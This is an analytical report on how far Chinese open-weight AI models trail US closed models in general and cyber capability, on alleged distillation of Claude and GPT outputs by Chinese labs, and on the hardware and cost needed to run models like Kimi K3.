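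There is a good case for relying on the harder tests, though. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and much cheaper model than GPT-5.5, scored 90 per cent or more on all three mathematics benchmarks, which suggests that these are now too easy to show differences between strong models. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them by their results, as a sceptic might suspect of a US agency grading a Chinese competitor.

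CAISI's method of matching models also lengthens the lag. It counts from GPT-5's release in August 2025, but on Epoch's index no closed model passed GPT-5 until November. By Epoch's count, a model exactly as good as GPT-5 would have been only about five months behind in late April. This can't fully explain the longer estimate, because CAISI's trend lines do not depend on a match with any single model.

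CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag of about six months, matching GLM-5.2, released in June, with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. But GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 on all seven benchmarks outside cyber, and CAISI listed no abstract reasoning test for GLM-5.2, though this was one of V4's weakest areas. Some of the apparent two-month gain may therefore come from the change of tests.

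### Public and private tests

Developers' own results make the lag look shorter still. DeepSeek's technical report put V4 roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, according to CAISI. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. Developers can see the questions on most public benchmarks and adjust a model until its scores improve.

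CAISI's two programming tests show how much this might matter. SWE-Bench Verified is a public set of real software problems. V4 solved 74 per cent of them and GPT-5.5 solved 81 per cent. PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. The tests also differ in difficulty, so V4's preparation for the public one may explain only part of why the gap is wider on PortBench.

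The same pattern appears across a broader set of 17 benchmarks. In spring 2026, open models were about four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. These figures come from a simpler calculation that needs no common scale. It uses a series of scores on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each score. For example, DeepSeek's R1 reached several scores in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1-preview had first reached 4.3 months earlier.

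Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, might also produce uneven scores.

Private tests can exaggerate the lag too. Testers often use another company's copy of a Chinese model to keep their questions away from its developer, and a badly configured copy can score lower than it should. They usually test closed models through the developers' own APIs, which may give those developers more chance to see the questions. CAISI avoided the configuration problem by running the weights itself and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' scores. Private results are still probably the better guide to how models perform on work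 that no developer has prepared them for.

### Cyber skills

Estimates of the lag agree more closely for hacking than for general ability. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested two Chinese models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated computer networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months.

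That range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the main simulated network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stall in a long attack because it plans badly, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

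CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, was six to seven months behind. He used a cyber version of the ECI, which combines about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure how well a model can build an exploit, a working attack on a software flaw. Lyptus Research estimated a lag of 5.7 months using 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months safety researchers find*.

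Kimi K3 has no comparable figure in months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. K3's overall cyber score came from a single 41-task benchmark, so it is much less certain than the others.

Open models can be just as far behind on skills unrelated to hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, from Tom's Hardware, cites a Mozilla report that puts the lag in general ability at four months.

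| Published | Source | What it compared | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open and closed models since January 2023 | ECI | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the US frontier | Item response theory, nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open and closed models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months; 6 under the stricter rule |
| Jul 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2, overall | Item response theory | About 6 months |
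| Jul 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, cyber | Item response theory | About 4 months |
| Jul 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and earlier closed models, cyber | Short tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Sep 2026 | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, furniture assembly | 60 photographs | About 7 months |
| Oct 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, cyber | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 months |

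### Test settings and unreleased models

The way evaluators run a test can change a score as much as several months of progress would. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, given a budget of two million tokens, could handle hacking tasks that take a human 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, that rose to 10.5 hours. Lyptus found that this measure had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget was equivalent to about ten months of progress, more than the lag between open and closed models. Giving open and closed models the same budget reduces the problem, but one model may make better use of extra tokens than another.

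Smaller testing choices also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and found that scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly as a result.

CAISI also turned off the filters around the closed models before testing their capabilities. This is the right way to compare what the models can do, but the public gets the filtered versions. For someone whose requests the filters would block, an open model that is six months behind may be more useful.

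All of these estimates leave out models that only their developers can test. Epoch AI can score a model only if it has enough public benchmark results, and notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. For example, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician is listed in Epoch's data as unreleased and has no score. Open models are therefore further behind the best models in existence than behind the best ones on sale, though outsiders cannot tell by how much.

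Measuring the lag up to an open model's launch can also slightly understate it, because the biggest Chinese developers now publish the weights nine to sixteen days after launch. This error is small in a six-month estimate but matters more if the true lag is only two or three months.

### Is the gap widening or narrowing?

There is no clear trend across all skills. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, but the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second covers five months. The gaps of 7 and 8 points aren't directly comparable either, because Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds results. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in the October 2025 data and 147 in the May 2026 data, while GPT-5 stayed at 150.

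On the set of 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and then grew through spring 2026, which is consistent with the small increase Epoch found. But R1 appeared four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, when few closed models of that kind existed, so any comparison that starts there is likely to show the gap growing.

The gap in cyber capabilities narrowed, at least until the summer of 2026. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for the latest ones. This is better evidence of a trend than most, because one organisation made both measurements with similar tests. Barry's estimate of six to seven months in October does not show that the gap has widened again, because he used different benchmarks.

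Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a week after Barry's estimate, may have narrowed the general gap. Of the leading American models, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index, so K3.1 Pro's lag on that measure was no longer than the time Opus 5.5 had been on sale. But the index has included public tests such as GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions on which even DeepSeek V4 came within a point of Opus 4.6. A high score on the index does not show that K3.1 Pro would do as well on private tests.

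Artificial Analysis's scores are also hard to compare over time. Its *GLM-5.3 (max)* scores that model 60 on the August version of the index, where the model ranked only eighth. K3.1 Pro's lower score of 55 in October almost certainly reflects a change in the index, not a weaker model.

### How long a dangerous ability stays out of reach

If Chinese developers keep publishing their best models, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will typically appear in a downloadable one about four to eight months later. AISI describes this interval as time for defenders to prepare. A company with access to the best closed models can use them to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before attackers have a similar model without safeguards.

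The estimates are less useful for predicting how long a particular ability will take to spread. They measure how long ago closed models reached the level open models have now, and the next step may take more or less time than the last. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had seen. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend.

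If open models stay six months behind that older trend, they would match Mythos Preview around May 2027, thirteen months after it appeared, because the trend would take seven months to reach that level and open models would need another six. They could match it much sooner if open developers can make a similar jump. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict which will happen. GLM-5.3 does not settle the question either. Z.ai launched it on August 14, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, and a lag of six to seven months from that date goes back only to January or February, before the April jump.

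An open model can still do harm when it lags far behind the closed frontier. Kimi K3 was well behind the American leaders in July, yet it completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, as UK AISI and CAISI reported. An attacker needs a model that can do the job, and such a model stays just as capable when closed models improve.

The time defenders get also depends on when they learn of a new ability. The months a laboratory keeps a powerful model private help them only if it warns software companies, which can then start work before the model goes on sale. An open-weight developer can also give defenders more time by holding back a model or weakening one skill before release, as Moonshot says it did with K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. The cyber lag could then grow while the general lag stayed short, so a single figure for all skills would be a poor guide to how much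 time defenders have.

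## How much of the released capability comes from closed US models?

Chinese developers have trained some of their models partly on answers from closed American models, a practice called distillation. There is fairly strong evidence that they did so on a large scale, but much weaker evidence about how much their models gained from it.

### What a student learns from a teacher

The developer sends many questions to a strong model (the teacher) and trains its own model (the student) to predict the answers token by token. With enough good examples, the student starts to break problems into steps, use tools and check its work much as the teacher does, even on new questions.

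Training a model on a stronger model's solutions takes less compute than having it discover the same skill by trial and error, because most of its own attempts fail. If a model solves a certain kind of programming problem once in 200 tries, its developer has to generate about 200 solutions to get one worth learning from. A teacher model that succeeds half the time supplies a good solution about every two tries. The teacher's solution also gives the student a target for every token, while a failed attempt shows only that something in it went wrong.

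A few thousand answers can be enough for a training set. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

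The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek used Claude this way. A student that learns from grades doesn't have to copy the teacher's answers, so it could in principle surpass the teacher at some tasks.

The student learns only from the teacher's answers to questions, without access to the teacher's weights. Skills and rare facts that the questions don't cover transfer weakly or not at all. The answers also contain very little about how the teacher's developer designed and trained it. The student's developer still needs a good pre-trained model to start from, and the chips to train and run it.

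### Permitted distillation and breaches of terms

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. They can also learn from another company's model if its licence permits. For example, the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms do the same unless it gives permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory that uses Claude there breaks Anthropic's rules whatever it does with the output. According to AsiaOne, distillation itself is not illegal, but the way a company gets access may be. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the term "illicit distillation" only for covert,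 industrial-scale copying without authorisation, and says that fraud and stolen credentials usually make it possible.

Lichtenberg (2026) places these accusations in a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* notes that critics point out that American developers trained their own models on other people's work, mostly without consent or payment. This is a fair criticism of the accusers, but it doesn't affect whether the accusations are true.

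### What the companies and US officials allege

OpenAI has complained of distillation since early 2025. By April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese companies of it, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February it said those three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it said it had since disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories, and that Alibaba's was the largest it had measured.

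| Company | Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

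Anthropic sells a competing product and supports export controls on China, so it has a stake in these claims, but its evidence about who sent the requests is fairly specific. Anthropic says account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that other companies saw some of the same actors on their own services. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

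There is less evidence about how the answers affected the student models. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.7. But Alibaba launched Qwen3.5 in February and published its Qwen3.6 models in April, so most of the 151 million exchanges came too late for those releases and could only have helped later models or later versions of the same ones.

US officials have gone further than Anthropic did in February. On July 22, six days after Kimi K3's launch, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. According to CyberScoop, he said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation but did not explain how the government knew.

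On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory about six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies allege, for example, that Moonshot has taken millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models since mid-2025, and that Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. The agencies call distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also object that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They are more cautious about Beijing's role, saying only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns.

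### How the companies and Beijing reply

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its report, and none of the six in the September advisory responded to requests for comment. But Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot AI's enterprise business, denied on July 21 that K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its performance to original work on the architecture.

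Another Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, replied to Kratsios that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15. Xia joked that Moonshot must have set a Guinness record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* ("White House official accuses Kimi of copying Anthropic, Kimi employee hits back").

Xia's dates make it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers, because pre-training such a large model takes far longer than two weeks. They don't rule out a late round of fine-tuning on those answers, which could take only days. They also don't address the charge that Moonshot had been collecting answers from older Claude models for a year. In September, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot had served Claude to some users in place of Kimi and kept the exchanges for training.

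China's Ministry of Commerce gave Beijing's first public reply in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), dated July 27. The ministry said the accusations lacked any evidence and amounted to a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Thinking Machines, for example, distilled Moonshot's K2.5, but Moonshot had published that model for others to use, while Anthropic forbids what it accuses Moonshot of doing.

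Chinese officials were less absolute in private. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu that month, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments.

### How much distillation can explain

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work described it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers also pointed to K3's technical innovations and to the lack of evidence for the White House's claim.

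Perhaps the most useful testimony came from Dean Ball, who leads work on strategic futures at OpenAI and had no obvious reason to flatter Moonshot. He attacked K3 because he thinks open-weight models reduce the returns on frontier research, but conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

Moonshot's technical work supports Ball's view. A standard language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. K3 replaces much of this with Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of the text. According to Huang, a text ten times as long takes only about ten times as much computation to train on. K3 also uses Attention Residuals, which changes how layers reuse the results of earlier layers, and a new training algorithm that Huang says lets the model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens as it otherwise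 would from 40 trillion. Moonshot says its structural changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. These are the company's own figures, but it had published a technical report on Attention Residuals in March, months before Fable came out.

Moonshot could not have found these designs in Claude's answers to coding questions, but it could have asked Claude for help with the research. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude to produce training data, and also to develop training infrastructure and study model architectures. Help with research would not count as distillation, but it would still make a Chinese laboratory's progress depend partly on American models.

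The volume of data is also small compared with the pre-training data. If the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot averaged 5,000 tokens each, they totalled 17 billion tokens, or about 0.1 per cent of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot pre-trained K2. The 5,000-token average is a guess, and coding sessions can be much longer, but even ten times as many tokens would be about 1 per cent.

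A small share of the data can still have a large effect, because post-training uses much less text than pre-training. Anthropic says its experiments produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Answers from American models therefore probably improved the way Chinese models carry out long tasks more than they added to the Chinese models' basic knowledge. Nobody has a good public estimate of that improvement. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, calls the effectiveness and cost of distillation unresolved. A developer could measure the improvement by training the same base model with and without the American models' answers.

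Moonshot's planning suggests that copying other models' answers cannot replace computing power. The company expects the time between its major releases to increase from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### From a closed model to a public download

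Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights, but some of Claude's skill has probably reached people who have never dealt with Anthropic. If Anthropic is right, Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 partly on Claude's reasoning before releasing it, so everyone who downloaded the model has some of the capability Anthropic developed. Thinking Machines trained Inkling on Kimi K2.5's answers, so Inkling could also have acquired any skills that K2.5 had picked up from Claude.

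A closed developer's release policy doesn't determine who gets its model's abilities, because another developer can copy some of them and publish the result. The original safeguards don't carry over to the new model. Filters and account bans apply only to Anthropic's own service, and a developer collecting Claude's answers can leave out the refusals.

The capabilities of closed models can also spread without an open release. Reuters identified Chinese military researchers who had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, AsiaOne, 2026). Limiting access to a closed model seems to help prevent this. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use.

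Kimi K3 was close to the American leaders at coding but far behind them at exploit development, which suggests that the transfer from closed US models may be partial. The Decoder's explanation, which fits the distillation allegations, is that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. If so, filters that closed developers use to prevent direct misuse also make dangerous skills harder to copy.

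But K3 would look the same if Moonshot had never used Claude and had trained it on much more ordinary programming than hacking. DeepSeek V4 also trailed badly on abstract puzzles, which no safety filter blocks. And filters may protect less than The Decoder's explanation implies. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected answers contain little about them, because better general reasoning helps with almost everything. K3 may have gained some hacking ability this way and still have missed the specialised techniques.

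### Would sanctions stop it?

The Trump administration has tried to separate distillation from open release. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes officials defending open-weight models while accusing Moonshot of theft. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, wants Congress to pass the proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the government to add the laboratories involved to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. Other proposals include freezing companies' assets and prosecuting people under export control law. The government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*.

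The September advisory relies more on the American developers. The agencies suggest that developers improve detection and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know.

Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that sanctions can punish particular acts but leave the reasons for them in place. Chinese cities subsidise AI companies' computing costs and pay more if the chips are Chinese. One Beijing development zone refunds 40 per cent for domestic chips and 30 per cent for others. When Washington restricts foreign chips, Sun says, companies depend more on this support and have more reason to meet the state's goals by whatever means they can, including distillation. More distillation then leads to calls for tighter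 controls. Anthropic, by contrast, argues that chip restrictions limit how much distillation a laboratory can do.

The subsidies explain why companies use Chinese chips better than why they copy Claude. Any developer would be tempted by good answers that cost much less than the research behind them, and Sun accepts that easy access to American models may be the simpler explanation. His argument about sanctions holds either way, because a laboratory that lost access to Claude would still want the same skills and could look for them in its own research or in models other developers have published.

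## How many actors end up able to run a near-frontier model?

Probably ten to twenty organisations could train a near-frontier model in late 2026, while tens of thousands could afford to run a published one. Hundreds of millions of people could download the file, but almost none own a machine that could load it. Fewer people can modify such a model well than can run it, because modifying it takes experience with training as well as hardware.

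| Group | What it takes | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Could train one | Tens of millions of dollars of compute or more, and a research team | 10 to 20 organisations |
| Could download one | Broadband and a two-terabyte disk | Hundreds of millions of people |
| Could run one at useful scale | About $75 an hour in rent, or $400,000 and up to buy a server, and a competent engineer | Tens of thousands of organisations; no count exists |
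| Could modify one well | The same hardware or much more, good training data and experienced staff | Hundreds to a few thousand teams; no count exists |

Only the number of actors that train these models is based on anything like a list. Meinhardt and colleagues named more than a dozen Chinese developers of strong open models, and The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* lists eleven of them, including Huawei and the start-up StepFun. Some of these developers are well behind the frontier, and a handful of American companies also belong in the count. A few other companies and governments could buy the chips and hire the staff to train such a model if they decided to.

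The other group sizes are guesses. The estimate of how many actors can run a model is based on the price of doing so, which many companies, universities, government agencies and criminal groups can afford. It could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

### Fitting Kimi K3 into memory

To run a model quickly, a computer has to hold all the model's weights in the memory of its accelerators, the chips (usually GPUs) that do the arithmetic. At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes, but the file is 1.56 terabytes. Part of the difference comes from K3's number format, which adds a shared exponent to each block of weights, according to the cloud company Hyperstack. The standard version of that format uses one extra byte for every 32 weights, which would bring the total to about 1.49 terabytes. The rest probably comes from parts of the model that Moonshot stores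 at higher precision.

The small difference between 1.4 and 1.56 terabytes determines which machines can run K3. Eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes each have 1,536 gigabytes in total, which is barely enough for 1.4 terabytes and too little for 1.56. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters would take up about 0.8 terabytes at four bits each, so it fits on much more common hardware.

The table below compares both models with the usual servers, most of which have eight accelerators. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) collected posted prices from 75 rental companies. The last column is its median price for November 2026 multiplied by the number of accelerators.

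| Accelerators | Total memory | Holds V4 Pro? | Holds K3? | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s, 80 GB each | 640 GB | No | No | $31 |
| 8 H200s, 141 GB each | 1,128 GB | Yes | No | $37 |
| 8 B200s, 180 GB each | 1,440 GB | Yes | No | $64 |
| 16 H200s, 141 GB each | 2,256 GB | Yes | Yes | $74 |
| 8 B300s, 288 GB each | 2,304 GB | Yes | Yes | $75 |

The instructions for running Moonshot AI's K3 on vLLM, a popular program for serving models, therefore list a minimum of eight GB300s, which are B300s paired with NVIDIA's own processors, or eight comparable AMD chips. For production traffic, they list several such servers as the recommended setup. According to the hosting company Northflank, Moonshot suggests 64 or more accelerators for production and has published no minimum.

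K3 needs more hardware than its predecessors. Moonshot AI's November 2025 guide to Kimi K2 Thinking lists one server with eight H200s as the minimum. To run K3, an organisation that bought such a server would need a second one or heavier compression, which usually reduces accuracy somewhat. The single server could run V4 Pro, but CAISI found V4 Pro comparable to a closed model from August 2025, so by December 2026 it is about sixteen months behind and no longer near-frontier. The number of organisations able to run a near-frontier model can therefore fall when developers release bigger models, even if no organisation gives up hardware.

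### One user's sixteen H200s

A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face discussion forum got K3 working on two servers with eight H200s each, apparently within a day or two of its release. The user first tried a special version of vLLM, but it loaded about 130 gigabytes onto every accelerator, no matter how many shared the work, and left too little memory for anything else. A rival program, SGLang, worked after two fixes and took 13 minutes to start.

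The weights took up 103 of each accelerator's 141 gigabytes of memory. A model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and this installation had room for about 309,000 tokens, shared among all its users. K3 can in principle handle a million tokens in one conversation, so the machine could run the model but not at its full context length.

It was also slow. A single user got about 17 tokens a second, and 54 simultaneous requests got 147 in total. At the median rent, that is about $139 per million tokens, while Moonshot charged $15 for output. The person running the installation had not reached its maximum speed and expected newer chips to be much faster, so a professional host's costs would be far lower. But for anyone without a steady stream of requests, buying answers from a host is much cheaper than running K3.

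The experiment shows that running K3 takes real skill, but that one capable person can do it with little help. The experimenter then posted the settings and scripts, so the next person needs less skill.

### What the machine costs

Prices for a server with eight B300s vary widely. The American supplier Exxact quoted $413,237 in October 2025. The British retailer Scan's *PNY NVIDIA DGX 8x B300 2,100GB AI Server System* lists one at £540,000, but only for pre-order with no delivery date. Servermall's *NVIDIA DGX B300* lists one in stock for €1.16 million before tax. The specifications differ, but much of the gap is probably the price of getting a scarce machine immediately. Exxact's version can draw about 15 kilowatts, so the buyer also needs a site that can power and cool it.

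Most organisations would do better to rent. DataPacket's *NVIDIA HGX B300 (8 GPUs)* lists the server from $40,228 a month, so a buyer paying Exxact's price would take about ten months to break even, excluding electricity. Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* lists a B300 at $9.50 an hour, close to Sarı's median of $9.32. Sarı found a typical discount of 46 per cent on the newest chips for customers who let the provider take the machine back at any time.

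A GPU with a listed price may not be available to rent. Sarı could confirm availability for only 10 per cent of B300 listings, compared with 30 per cent for the older H100. Many companies don't report their stock, so most of the other listings may have been available too. Still, other evidence suggests a shortage. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen by 40 per cent, partly because open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5 had increased demand.

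According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Much of this computing power goes to a few very large companies, so the number of organisations with access to a suitable server has probably grown more slowly.

### Compared with the cost of training

Training costs are harder to establish, because developers rarely publish them in full. Taboga cites estimates of about $79 million in compute for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model at under $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

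NVIDIA (2026) lists the size of K3's training data as undisclosed. A rough estimate can assume 20 trillion tokens, the figure Moonshot's enterprise chief mentioned when describing K3's training algorithm. By the usual rule of six operations per active parameter per token, training would have taken 6 × 104 billion × 20 trillion, or about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can do perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so the run would take 8.7 million H100-hours. At Sarı's median of $3.92 an hour, that costs about $34 million.

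This leaves out salaries, failed experiments and post-training, and Moonshot surely didn't pay the posted rate for every chip. Even so, the final training run alone cost roughly 850 times as much as a month's rent on a server that can run the finished model.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Capabilities would spread even if nobody published any weights, because training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes this with two functions. Hardware prices determine how many operations *b* a developer can buy with *i* dollars: *b = f_h(i)*. Algorithm quality determines the performance *p* the developer gets from those operations: *p = f_a(b)*. Together they give *p = f_a(f_h(i))*. Chips and algorithms both improve over time, so the same investment produces a better model.

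Improvement has two consequences. The access effect is that a given level of performance needs less investment, so more organisations can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given investment yields higher performance, so the biggest spenders reach new levels first. Pilz and colleagues adapted this distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to training data.

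Pilz and colleagues illustrate both effects with a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with a given capability. The large developer can do so after one round of improvements, the company after two and the individual after three. By then the large developer has moved on to a more capable model, so a capability can reach almost everyone while the leader stays ahead.

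This basic version assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then drop that assumption, noting that publishing a model's weights lets others use it without the investment needed to train it. In their example, the company and the individual would get capability X as soon as the large developer published its weights, provided they could pay to run the model.

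K3 gives an idea of how much time open weights can save a small organisation. Moonshot published the model's weights eleven days after launch. Waiting for training to become affordable would take much longer. Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same capability takes about six times less training compute each year. At that rate, if hardware prices stayed the same, a $34 million training run would cost about $5.7 million after one year, $940,000 after two and $157,000 after three. The cost would take nearly four years to fall to $40,000, the price of renting a server for a month. The four-year figure is rough, and a small organisation would wait longer if it didn't learn about better algorithms, which leading developers increasingly keep to themselves.

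Open release changes the performance effect much less. Everyone who gets the weights reaches the trainer's level, but the organisations with the most compute still reach the next level first. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's computing bill, which covers serving customers as well as training, was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. Published weights can still weaken a leader's position because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, some tasks have a ceiling beyond which better performance is of little use. If last year's model already reaches that ceiling, someone using it for such a task loses little.

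The cost of running a model has also fallen. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been dropping five- to tenfold a year. Faster chips, better software and more efficient models have more than offset a rise in chip rental prices. Sarı's median for the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, though the mix of chips in that group changed.

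### Models that fit on a gaming card

*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts the price of NVIDIA's new consumer gaming cards at about $2,000, compared with $25,000 or more for one H100, a server GPU. Anyone can buy a consumer card in a shop and put it in an ordinary computer. Sarı reports a median rent of 72 cents an hour for the top card, the RTX 5090.

An RTX 5090 graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, a fiftieth of what K3's weights need, so its owner has to use a much smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on one of these cards matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier. For example, in late July 2025 Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 with about 30 billion parameters, which takes up about 15 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. It scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 less than eight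 months earlier.

If this were still true, millions of people could run a near-frontier model at home, and the estimate of tens of thousands of organisations would be far too low. It probably isn't quite true now, and may not have been in 2025. Epoch warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the gap on real work could be longer.

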